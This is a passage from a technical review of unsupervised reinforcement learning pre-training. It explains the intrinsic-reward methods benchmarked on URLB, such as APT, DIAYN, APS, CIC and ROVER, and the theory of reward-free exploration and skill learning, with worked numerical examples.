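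URLB has little irreducible noise for an agent to get stuck on, because the simulator's physics determines the next posture from the current posture and torques. The benchmark therefore hardly tests this problem, and Disagreement's main advantage over ICM should matter much less there than on a real robot.

### Entropy: APT and ProtoRL

Data-based methods try to spread the agent's observations as widely as possible. Entropy is the usual measure of spread:

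$$H(z)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z)\big]$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability density of the vectors the agent visits. Entropy is low if the agent keeps returning to a few postures and high if it divides its time among many. However, $p(z)$ is unknown, and learning a density over images is hard.

APT (Active Pre-Training) avoids learning one by looking at distances. Take $n$ visited points, and let $v_i$ be the volume of the smallest ball around point $i$ that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours. The density near that point is then roughly $k/(n v_i)$, so $-\log p$ equals $\log v_i$ plus a constant. The volume grows with the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which means that entropy is high when points are far from their neighbours. Liu and Abbeel average over all $k$ neighbours for stability and turn each point's contribution into a reward:

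$$r_t^{\text{APT}}=\log\Big(c+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert z_t-z^{(j)}\rVert^{n_z}\Big)$$

The vectors $z^{(j)}$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of $z_t$, $n_z$ is the number of dimensions of $z$, and $c$ is a constant set to 1.

For example, suppose an agent on a line has visited the points 0, 1 and 2, and $k$ is 1. The reward is then $\log(1+\text{distance})$, where distance is measured to the nearest visited point. Going to 10, a distance of 8, earns $\log 9$, or 2.20. Going to 1.5, a distance of 0.5, earns $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, and returning to 1 earns $\log 1$, which is 0. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the reward for returning would be minus infinity. The logarithm also limits the gain from extreme distances. Going to 82, a distance of 80, would earn only 4.39.

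The exponent has a strong effect in more dimensions. Liu and Abbeel compress images to 15 numbers, so a distance of 2 becomes 32,768 inside the logarithm, while a distance of 0.5 becomes 0.00003. Small differences between observations then have almost no effect. URLB's version of the formula drops the exponent, which makes it more sensitive to small differences, and uses 12 neighbours.

URLB's APT looks for neighbours only within the random batch, because searching the whole buffer would be expensive. This makes the reward noisy. With 1,024 of a million transitions in each batch, a posture that the agent has visited 1,000 times will be missing from about 36 percent of batches. In those batches it can look new, unless a similar posture happens to be there. ProtoRL replaces the random batch with prototypes, the centres of clusters that it learns from the buffer. URLB's version has 512 prototypes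 and computes the reward, up to scaling, as

$$r_t^{\text{Proto}}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\lVert z_t-c^{(j)}\rVert$$

where the $c^{(j)}$ are the prototypes nearest to $z_t$, with $k=3$. Laskin and colleagues describe this as a more accurate estimate of entropy.

To make distances meaningful, APT originally trained its encoder by contrastive learning, which pulls two altered copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart. In URLB, APT instead uses forward and inverse dynamics models similar to ICM's. Maximizing entropy also doesn't by itself keep the agent from being drawn to the television, since two frames of static are far apart unless the encoder maps them to similar vectors.

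### Mutual information and the problem of small differences

Competence-based methods draw a skill $w$ at random, let the policy act with it, and try to make the resulting observations depend on the skill. Mutual information measures that dependence:

$$I(z;w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,w)}{p(z)\,p(w)}\right]$$

It is zero if the skill has no effect on what the agent does. There are two ways to expand it. Writing the joint probability as $p(w\mid z)\,p(z)$ cancels $p(z)$, and writing it as $p(z\mid w)\,p(w)$ cancels $p(w)$:

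$$I(z;w)=\mathbb{E}[\log p(w\mid z)]-\mathbb{E}[\log p(w)]=H(w)-H(w\mid z)$$

$$I(z;w)=\mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid w)]-\mathbb{E}[\log p(z)]=H(z)-H(z\mid w)$$

The conditional entropy $H(w\mid z)$ measures how uncertain the skill remains once the observation is known, and $H(z\mid w)$ measures how much observations vary within a single skill.

The mutual information $H(w)-H(w\mid z)$ can reach its maximum with hardly any movement. Suppose a walker has two equally likely skills, so $H(w)=\log 2=0.69$. It lies on the floor and holds its knee at 10 degrees for one skill and 12 degrees for the other. The knee angle determines the skill, so $H(w\mid z)$ is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69. A walker that ran forward for one skill and backward for the other would also score 0.69, because the number of skills sets the maximum.

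Rewriting the objective as $H(z)-H(z\mid w)$ doesn't by itself solve this, since both expressions are the same quantity. If the running walker spreads its time evenly over 200 postures, 100 for each skill, then $H(z)=\log 200=5.30$ and $H(z\mid w)=\log 100=4.61$, and the difference is again 0.69. But the new form changes how an algorithm estimates the terms. It requires a separate estimate of $H(z)$, and an algorithm that uses nearest-neighbour distances for this explicitly rewards the agent for spreading out. In the CIC paper, Laskin and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to the estimators, not to mutual information as a goal. They add that with enough skills, $H(w)-H(w\mid z)$ would also force the agent into varied behaviour, because each skill needs observations that distinguish it, but that the methods in use had too few skills.

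DIAYN uses $H(w)-H(w\mid z)$ and APS uses $H(z)-H(z\mid w)$, according to the original papers and URLB's appendix. URLB's main text swaps the two expressions.

### DIAYN, SMM, APS and CIC

DIAYN takes its name from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. They train a discriminator $q(w\mid z)$, a network that guesses the skill from the observation, and reward the agent when the guess is good:

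$$r_t^{\text{DIAYN}}=\log q(w\mid z_t)-\log p(w)$$

With 16 equally likely skills, as in URLB, the reward is 0 when the discriminator assigns every skill the same probability and $\log 16$, or about 2.77, when it assigns the correct skill a probability of 1. Replacing the unknown $p(w\mid z)$ with a learned $q$ makes the average reward a lower bound on the mutual information, so increasing the average reward raises the minimum value the mutual information can have.

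Eysenbach and colleagues were aware of the knee-angle problem, noting that a slight difference in states is enough to tell skills apart. They add a term to the objective that makes each skill's actions as random as possible. A skill that acts randomly but must stay recognisable has to keep well away from the states other skills visit, or its randomness would carry it into them. On grid worlds, they prove that the only optimum divides the states evenly among the skills, with each skill covering its share uniformly, which would be excellent exploration.

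URLB's version of DIAYN lacks this protection because it uses DDPG, whose actor is deterministic apart from fixed-size noise. Eysenbach and colleagues point out in a footnote that their objective reduces to plain mutual information for deterministic policies. URLB also draws a new skill every 50 steps, while the original kept one for a whole episode. DIAYN's results on the benchmark therefore come from a weaker version of the method.

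State Marginal Matching (SMM) starts from a target distribution $p^*(z)$ over observations, and trains the agent to visit them in those proportions. Its reward in URLB has four terms:

$$r_t^{\text{SMM}}=\log p^*(z_t)-\log q_w(z_t)-\log p(w)+\log d(w\mid z_t)$$

Here $q_w(z)$ is a learned density of the observations that skill $w$ visits, and $d(w\mid z)$ is a discriminator like DIAYN's. On average, $-\log q_w$ contributes $H(z\mid w)$ and the last two terms contribute $I(z;w)$, which sum to $H(z)$. With a uniform target, SMM therefore maximises the entropy of all the observations the agent visits, with each skill covering part of them. The drawback is that SMM has to learn a density, which APT was designed to avoid.

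APS combines APT with the successor features of VISR. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *APS*, use the reward

$$r_t^{\text{APS}}=u_t^{\top}w+r_t^{\text{APT}}$$

where $u_t$ is a learned feature vector of length 1 and $w$ is a random vector of length 1. The first term stands for $-H(z\mid w)$ and is largest when the features point in the same direction as the skill. The second stands for $H(z)$. The first term always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the second can reach about 3.5 in their Atari version, which has five features, so a large part of the reward is for spreading out.

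Liu and Abbeel use two small grid worlds to motivate combining VISR with APT. In the easy one, the agent must fetch a key to open a passage to its goal, and the hard one has two keys and two passages. VISR did better than APT with one key, but APT did much better with two. VISR could infer the task quickly but explored too little to cope with the second key.

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), which came out after URLB, looks at a transition $\tau=(o_t,o_{t+1})$ instead of a single observation. One network turns the transition into a vector and another does the same for the skill. The score $f(\tau,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a constant called the temperature. CIC trains both networks to maximise

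$$\log q(\tau\mid w)=f(\tau,w)-\log\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp f(\tau_j,w)$$

The sum runs over $N$ transitions, one from skill $w$ and the rest serving as wrong answers. The expression is large when the skill matches its own transition better than the others. It can't exceed $\log N$, or 6.93 for 1,024 transitions, so it can separate many more behaviours than a discriminator with 16 skills, whose limit is 2.77.

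The reward itself is a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy, as in APT, computed on the transition vectors $h$ and their neighbours $h^{(j)}$:

$$r_t^{\text{CIC}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\lVert h_t-h^{(j)}\rVert$$

Laskin and colleagues tried several rewards and chose this as the simplest that performed well, though a figure caption in the paper describes adding the contrastive term to it. If entropy is the whole reward, it has no skill term, so an actor could in principle ignore $w$ and still get a high reward. Any pressure towards distinct skills then comes indirectly, through how the skills shape the vectors.

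| Method | Expression it estimates | Skill vector | Direct reward for spreading out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | $H(w)-H(w\mid z)$ | One of 16 | None in URLB |
| SMM | $H(z\mid w)+I(z;w)$ | One of 4 | Learned density |
| APS | $H(z)-H(z\mid w)$ | 10 continuous numbers | Nearest neighbours |
| CIC | $H(\tau)-H(\tau\mid w)$ | 64 continuous numbers | Nearest neighbours |

### When a fall ends the episode

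DIAYN's formula helps explain the hopper experiment in the CIC paper, where a constant reward of 1 beat DIAYN in OpenAI Gym and both scored almost nothing in the DeepMind Control Suite. Once the discriminator does better than chance, DIAYN's reward is usually positive. In Gym, a fall ends the episode, so the hopper can earn up to $\log K$ more for each step it stays upright, where $K$ is the number of skills. Control Suite episodes have a fixed length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behaviour is best, and the hopper can make its skills recognisable by lying down in slightly different ways.

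This makes earlier successes harder to interpret. In Gym, Eysenbach and colleagues saw hoppers learn to balance, hop in both directions and dive without task reward. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) set the reward of Gym's hopper and walker to zero, trained a group of policies only to differ from one another, and found that hopping and walking emerged. The paper attributes these behaviors to diversity, but a comparison with a constant reward is needed to tell how much episode termination contributed. The CIC paper's experiment covers only the hopper, so it doesn't show how Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated cheetah learned to run and flip.

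Burda and colleagues had already warned that intrinsic rewards can leak information about a task if they stop at the end of an episode. They instead let the intrinsic return continue past "game over", so an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to get back. Without using the game's score, agents trained this way found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge than agents whose intrinsic return ended at death. The latter were probably too cautious, since they could lose all future reward by making a risky jump into an unknown room.

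### Rewards that shift as the agent learns

In the example on the line, going to 10 earned 2.20. That point is now in the buffer, so going there again earns 0, and going to 9 earns $\log 2$, or 0.69.

How a reward changes during training depends on its family. Prediction rewards shrink wherever the agent gathers data. Entropy rewards shift towards other regions after each visit, because those regions become relatively rarer. DIAYN's reward can grow, because the discriminator gets better at recognising each skill and then rewards the policy for keeping the difference it has found. This may be stable, but it could also lock in a small difference that appeared early by chance.

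The critic lags behind these changes. Its target combines up-to-date rewards with a prediction learned from earlier rewards. That prediction comes from the slow copy of the critic, and each target reaches only three steps ahead, so when a distant region stops giving reward, the critic's value estimates for the postures that lead there take many updates to fall. In the meantime, the actor keeps heading for a region that is no longer new.

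*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* describes the cycle that can result. Once a region becomes predictable, the policy moves on. While the agent is elsewhere, the predictor partly forgets the region, so visiting it earns reward again and the policy returns. A snapshot's critic therefore reflects whatever was novel around the time it was saved.

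The size of the rewards drifts too, which makes it hard to choose a learning rate or any other fixed setting. Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, and Liu and Abbeel divide APT's reward by its running mean. Dividing by the mean keeps the average reward near 1 even when everything is familiar, which amplifies whatever small differences remain. Burda and colleagues also tried separate value predictions for the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, partly because only the intrinsic reward changes over time. To their surprise, this was no better than a single prediction when both returns ended with the episode.

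### Empowerment: a reward that stays fixed

One way around a shifting reward is to compute it before training. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, do this with empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent could have over its future from a given state $s$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(s';a\mid s)$$

Empowerment is the mutual information between the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, maximized over the distribution of actions. Because of this maximization, it depends on the state and not on the agent's current policy. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in one step. On a grid with four moves and the option to wait, an open square has five possible next positions, so its empowerment is $\log 5$, or 1.61. A corner has three, so its empowerment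 is $\log 3$, or 1.10.

Looking only one step ahead misses a lot, and looking too far ahead also fails, because the agent can then reach nearly every square from nearly everywhere. In Schneider and colleagues' grid world, 32-step empowerment is almost flat. They therefore add up empowerment over all horizons with less weight on longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+k})} I(s_{t+k+1};a_t,\dots,a_{t+k}\mid s_t)$$

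$H$ is the episode length and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The agent pre-trains with this value as its reward, then learns to reach particular goal squares.

With pre-training, REINFORCE learned clearly faster than from random weights across all possible goals. The advantage was smaller with an actor and critic, and there was no clear improvement with PPO. Schneider and colleagues report that the Deep Q-Network learned faster and reached a better final result, although they call the difference minor in a figure caption. They suggest that empowerment steadies learning in much the same way as techniques that PPO already includes. Pre-training may also help simply because an agent that heads for well-connected squares starts fine-tuning close to many goals.

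Computing the fixed reward requires the probability of every transition, which is easy on a small grid but a serious obstacle for a walker with continuous torques. The reward also doesn't fall with repeated visits, so it doesn't push the agent to see the whole environment.

### ROVER: coverage by the final policy

ROVER, the June 2026 method from *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, goes after the problem of policies that discover regions and then abandon them. It optimises the occupancy $d^\pi(x)$, the share of discounted time that a fixed policy $\pi$ spends in each state $x$. With a finite number of states, the simplest version of the objective is to minimise

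$$J(\pi)=\sum_x d^\pi(x)^2$$

If there are four states and the policy stays in one of them, $J$ is 1. If it splits its time equally between two, $J$ is 0.5, and if it splits its time equally among all four, $J$ is 0.25, the minimum. For images, ROVER uses a learned measure of similarity, so time spent in two similar states counts partly as time spent in the same one.

ROVER can calculate the occupancy without running the policy. It first learns a representation, then fits a linear model $T$ of how states and actions lead to next states. If $P_\pi$ describes the policy's choice of actions and $\nu_0$ the starting states, the occupancy is a geometric series with a closed form:

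$$d^\pi=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(TP_\pi)^t\nu_0=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma TP_\pi)^{-1}\nu_0$$

where $I$ is the identity. Differentiating this gives the direction in which to change the policy. There is no critic that has to chase a moving novelty reward, although the representation and the model still change as data comes in.

The calculation is unreliable where there is no data. For an unfamiliar state and action, the linear model predicts a vector close to zero, which adds almost nothing to $J$ and so makes them appear ideal to visit. ROVER corrects this by sending all unexplained predictions to an imaginary "sink" state with an adjustable cost. In a deliberately harsh test, the researchers fitted the model only to the latest batch of data in a row of rooms. The policy oscillated among the first few rooms without the sink, but reached more rooms with it while continuing to visit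 the earlier ones.

The main test outside grid worlds is a U-shaped maze in which the agent steers a ball. After 250,000 steps of pre-training, the researchers sampled 50 trajectories at a time from the final policy and counted the cells the ball visited. The table gives average coverage in percent, with the standard deviation over nine runs.

| Method | From images | From position and velocity |
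|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 75.9 ± 12.2 | 75.9 ± 12.2 |
| RND | 23.6 ± 12.3 | 47.7 ± 18.1 |
| SMM | 25.2 ± 14.4 | 60.1 ± 18.9 |
| APT | 65.0 ± 27.8 | 65.3 ± 11.8 |
| CIC | 20.5 ± 10.6 | 82.0 ± 7.2 |
| ROVER | 81.3 ± 6.3 | 83.2 ± 4.6 |

When learning from images, every older method in the table ended pre-training with a policy that covered less of the maze than random actions did. When learning from position and velocity, CIC was the only older method that covered more. This supports the claim that shifting rewards can leave behind a narrow policy, at least in this maze. The evidence that ROVER is much better is weaker, because its lead over random actions is 5 to 7 points and the test measures what it optimises. Random actions also cover a U-shaped maze easily, whereas they mostly make a walker fall over. ROVER can't yet be tested on the walker because the published version handles only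 discrete actions.

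## What theory guarantees when the reward is not yet known

ROVER and the entropy methods rest on the idea that an agent with experience of the whole environment is ready for any task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise for environments with a finite number of states. It proves how many episodes of exploration are enough to solve any task revealed later, and the minimum number that any method needs.

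### Explore first, plan later

The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps. An action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities that the agent doesn't know. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return, without a discount, lies between 0 and $H$. The protocol has two phases:

1. In the exploration phase, the agent runs $K$ episodes and records its states and actions. It receives no reward.
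2. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function $r$ and must compute a policy from its recorded data alone. It can no longer act in the environment.

The policy $\hat\pi$ is $\epsilon$-optimal if its expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\star}(s_1;r)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1;r)\big]\le\epsilon$$

Here $V^{\hat\pi}(s_1;r)$ is the expected return of $\hat\pi$ from the starting state $s_1$, and $V^\star$ is that of the best policy. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that, with probability at least $1-p$, finds an $\epsilon$-optimal policy for every reward function after at most

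$$c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^7S^4A\,\iota^3}{\epsilon}\right]$$

episodes. The constant $c$ is the same for all environments, and $\iota=\log(SAH/(p\epsilon))$ grows slowly.

The guarantee covers all rewards at once, including those designed to exploit errors in the data, so the same dataset can be reused for any number of tasks. This matters most where data is expensive. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial that researchers ran with one outcome in mind and later need to reanalyse for others.

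### Reaching every state that matters

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so no agent can learn what happens there. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at $h$ with probability at least $\delta$, and they ignore the rest. This is safe because reaching a state can add at most $H$ to the return. There are $SH$ state-step pairs, so the insignificant ones contribute at most $SH\times\delta\times H$. Setting $\delta=\epsilon/(2SH^2)$ limits their total contribution to $\epsilon/2$.

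To reach the significant states, the agent gives itself a separate reward for each combination of state and step, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An existing algorithm, EULER, learns policies that maximise each reward. The agent changes each policy to act at random once it arrives, so that it tries every action there. It then gathers its dataset by repeatedly picking a policy at random from all those learned and running it for an episode.

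If $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the probability that an episode in this dataset contains action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, then for every significant state and every policy $\pi$,

$$P^\pi_h(s,a)\le 2SAH\,\mu_h(s,a).$$

For example, with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the factor $2SAH$ is 8,000. If some policy takes a particular action in a particular state in half its episodes, then at least one in 16,000 episodes of the dataset contains that action in that state.

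The agent estimates transition probabilities from counts and plans in the resulting model. With enough data, the model's estimate of the return is within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every policy and every reward. The estimate may be $\epsilon$ too low for the best policy and $\epsilon$ too high for the one the agent chooses, so the chosen policy is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best. If the planner is approximate, its error is added to this bound.

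This proof gives only partial support to entropy as an intrinsic reward. Jin and colleagues show that a policy with exactly the maximum entropy has similar coverage, but a policy that only approximates the maximum must come within about $1/S$ of it. The known algorithm for finding such a policy needs a number of episodes that grows with $S^5$. Rare states add little to entropy, and one with probability 0.001 contributes only 0.007. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) instead starts from the sum of $\log\mu_h(s,a)$ over all states, actions and steps. If a probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, this sum falls by 2.3, so a policy that maximises it can't neglect rare states.

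### The price of not knowing the reward

Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with their guarantee needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, while a known reward requires only about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. Both figures are for environments whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. If the probabilities can change from step to step, both figures grow by a factor of $H$. Ridel and Cohen prove the lower bound for that case, $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$, which an earlier algorithm by Ménard and colleagues matches up to logarithmic factors. In both cases, not knowing the reward multiplies the required number of episodes by $S$.

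This factor comes from having to learn the probability of every state an action can lead to. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states, each with probability 0.01, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If the agent knows the reward of each state in advance, it only needs to estimate the average reward, with a typical error of at most 0.005. But it will have seen some states slightly too often and others too rarely. If the reward is revealed only later, it could be 1 for exactly the states the agent saw too often and 0 for the others, and the errors would then add up to about 0.04. To bring this worst case down to 0.005, the agent would need about 64 times as much data.

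The table compares how much data is needed for 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and an error of 0.1, which is 1 percent of the maximum return. It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, so only the ratios are informative.

| What the agent must solve | Order of the cost | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One known task | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 40 million |
| Four known tasks, learned together | $SAH^3\log M/\epsilon^2$, with $M=4$ | 55 million |
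| Four known tasks, learned separately | $MSAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 160 million |
| Any task, revealed afterwards | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 4 billion |

The second row uses a result from *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The paper's algorithm is given all $M$ rewards from the start and devotes more of its episodes to those with the least certain estimates. By these figures, preparing for any possible task takes 25 times as many episodes as learning four tasks separately from scratch. It takes as many episodes as separate learning when there are about 100 tasks, one for each state, and as many as Chen and Zhang's joint learning when there are around $e^{100}$ tasks.

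These comparisons may make reward-free exploration look worse than it is, because the guarantee covers every conceivable reward. Ridel and Cohen also study an easier problem, in which the agent explores without reward but the later task comes from a fixed class of moderate size. The cost is then on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^4}{\epsilon}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is very small, the first term dominates and the extra factor of $S$ disappears. In the example, however, the second term is still 4 billion, and it remains the larger of the two until $\epsilon$ falls below 0.001. URLB also fixes its twelve tasks in advance, so this setting resembles the benchmark more closely than a guarantee for every reward does.

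### Larger environments

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless for a walker, whose 24 readings vary continuously. The agent has to generalise from postures it has seen to similar ones. One way to formalise this is to assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The number of samples needed then depends on $d$ and not on $S$. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an algorithm for this setting that explores by rewarding the agent in proportion to its uncertainty. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, find that not knowing the reward doesn't increase the number of samples needed in linear environments. This is consistent with the factor of $S$ above, because the linear class also includes environments in which learning to maximise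 a single known reward already takes many samples.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation*, go further and allow any class $\mathcal F$ of functions for predicting returns, subject to some conditions. Their algorithm, GFA-RFE, measures its uncertainty about a pair $x$ of state and action by

$$D^2(x)=\sup_{f_1,f_2\in\mathcal F}\frac{(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2}{\lambda+\sum_i (f_1(x_i)-f_2(x_i))^2/\sigma_i^2}.$$

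The $x_i$ are the pairs the agent has already tried, $\sigma_i^2$ is an estimate of how noisy each one is, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The uncertainty is high if two functions agree on the data so far but disagree at $x$. Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains only straight lines through the origin, and the agent has four data points at $x=1$. Ignoring $\lambda$ and taking $\sigma_i=1$, the squared uncertainty is $1/4$ at $x=1$ and $100/4=25$ at $x=10$, because the gap between two lines with different slopes grows with distance from the origin.

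GFA-RFE uses this uncertainty as its intrinsic reward. When it fits its predictions, it gives more weight to less noisy data, both in exploration and in planning. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the number of episodes it needs is on the order of

$$\frac{H^2\,\log N_{\mathcal F}\,\dim(\mathcal F)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\log N_{\mathcal F}$ measures the size of the function class and $\dim(\mathcal F)$ measures how often new data can still reveal disagreement between its functions. For an environment with finitely many states, both are around $SA$. On the earlier reward scale, this gives $H^4S^2A^2/\epsilon^2$, which is $HA$ times the best bound for that case, or 40 times in the example.

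The guarantee requires that $\mathcal F$ contain the exact result of every one-step update of a value function and that the algorithm be able to compute $D$ to within a constant factor. Nobody has shown that the walker's neural networks satisfy these conditions. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replace $D^2$ with the variance among several networks that predict returns. This is close to Disagreement, except that Disagreement's networks predict the next observation.

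The researchers tested GFA-RFE on URLB's walker and quadruped, using joint readings as input. Each agent explored without reward. The researchers then added task rewards to its data and trained a policy on that data, with no fine-tuning in the environment. Average returns over the eight tasks were 689 for Disagreement, 677 for GFA-RFE, 668 for RND, 659 for APT and 277 for DIAYN. Disagreement was best on six tasks and GFA-RFE on one, the walker's stand task, where it scored 925 against APT's 891. The top four methods are hard to rank, because each had only eight runs and GFA-RFE's standard deviations ranged from 34 to 146. GFA-RFE, which was derived from theory, therefore performed about as well as the best heuristics, but these results show no advantage from its guarantee.

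### A dataset is not a set of weights

Every guarantee so far concerns a dataset, or a model the agent builds from one, and assumes the agent gets no further practice after exploration. URLB instead discards the data, keeps the agent's weights and allows further practice. An agent could therefore satisfy Jin and colleagues' theorem and gain nothing in URLB if its weights at the end of exploration were no better than random ones, while an agent with an incomplete dataset could do well because its policy happens to be close to one that walks.

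Handing over a policy makes sense when the agent can't apply the new reward to its old data. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* gives this as the motivation for ROVER. If a robot finds out whether it has succeeded only by reaching the goal, no one can label its old transitions with the reward. The policy then matters most, because it determines how soon the robot first reaches the goal.

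### The best starting point against the worst reward

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) give the most direct theory of starting points in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They study skill learning by mutual information, the principle behind DIAYN, in the idealised case where each skill can be any policy.

A policy can be represented by its occupancy $\rho(s)$ over states $s$, the quantity that ROVER optimises. The expected reward, $\sum_s\rho(s)r(s)$, is linear in $\rho$. The occupancies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a convex shape with corners, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Every reward therefore has an optimal policy at some corner. Each corner is also optimal for some reward.

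Suppose the agent starts with occupancy $\rho$ and moves to $\rho^*$ once it knows the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting as

$$C(\rho,r)=\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb E_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb E_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big].$$

The regret is the reward the agent still misses after adapting. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$, is a charge for moving. It is zero if the agent stays where it started and large if it moves to states it rarely visited before. The main theorem is

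$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\,C(\rho,r)=\max_{p(w)} I(s;w),$$

where $w$ is the skill. The starting point with the lowest worst-case cost is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, and that cost equals the mutual information.

To see why, note that the agent can always move to the best policy $\rho^+$, which gives zero regret and an adaptation penalty of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^+\|\rho)$. If an adversary chooses the reward $r(s)=\log(\rho^+(s)/\rho(s))$, no other move gives a lower total of regret and penalty. The best starting point therefore minimises the KL divergence from the farthest achievable policy. A classical result in information theory shows that this starting point is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information.

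An example with three states, each a room, shows what the theorem guarantees and what it does not. The agent chooses a door at the start and then stays in whichever room it lands in. The table gives the probability of landing in each room.

| Door | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Mutual information is highest when the agent uses A and B half the time each and never uses C. The average occupancy is then (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). A and B each have a divergence of 0.31 from it, so the mutual information is 0.31. C's divergence is only 0.15, so including C would lower the mutual information. If all three doors were equally likely, it would be 0.24.

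For an agent that starts from this average, the adaptation penalty is at most 0.31, whatever the reward. But if the task gives a reward of 1 in room 3 and nothing elsewhere, doors A and B each earn 0.10 on average, while door C earns 0.30. An agent that can only choose between its two skills, doors A and B, gets a third of the possible reward because it never learned to take door C.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove this is a general problem. All skills in use must have the same divergence from the average occupancy, so each new skill adds another equation the average must satisfy. Except in special cases, this allows at most $S$ different skills, while the polytope can have up to $A^S$ corners. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. The limit doesn't matter in practice for a walker, whose postures form a continuum, but it shows that a longer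 skill vector need not produce more useful skills.

The positive result assumes that the agent can change its occupancy directly, as if it already knew how each change to its policy would affect the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call this somewhat unrealistic and acknowledge that learning these effects would probably require more exploration. A KL divergence of 0.31 therefore can't be converted into a number of fine-tuning steps. The result also assumes that the agent starts from the average of all its skills, whereas in URLB's procedure for skill-based methods it chooses one skill and trains it further.

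Later work tries to find the missing skills. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues that the diversity and separability of skills are critical for downstream tasks. It also proposes an algorithm based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between states. In theory, the algorithm can find every policy that might be an optimal starting point.

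### When the agent only has to choose a skill

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, replace idealised learning with a simpler kind of adaptation, in which the agent picks its best existing skill. They also replace the worst-case reward with a random one. For a finite number of states, each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the simplest case, variance $S$. If $J$ is the expected reward of the best skill, averaged over these draws, then

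$$J\ge\frac{I(w;s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx0.8,$$

or about half the mutual information. In the three-room example, doors A and B have a mutual information of 0.31, so the bound is 0.15. The actual value of $J$ is 0.68. Adding door C raises it to 0.72, although mutual information falls to 0.24 if the agent uses all three doors equally. The bound is therefore valid, but more mutual information does not always mean better adaptation, as Ji and colleagues also show with an example of their own.

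The guarantee fails in continuous environments. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills whose occupancies all lie within an arbitrarily small region. Mutual information then grows without limit, but all the skills earn nearly the same reward if the reward changes smoothly across states. This result formalizes the example of the walker that lies on the floor and holds its knee at slightly different angles. The guarantee also fails if rewards are more likely to vary in some directions than others, because the agent may have learned to control things that aren't rewarded in any task. Both conditions are realistic for a walker, whose tasks depend much more on speed and height than on the exact angle of a knee.

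### Theory for fine-tuning

In most of the recent theory, the agent computes its policy in the planning phase from stored data alone, without further interaction with the environment. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps this restriction and extends the explore-then-plan protocol to models built from kernels, which measure similarity between states.

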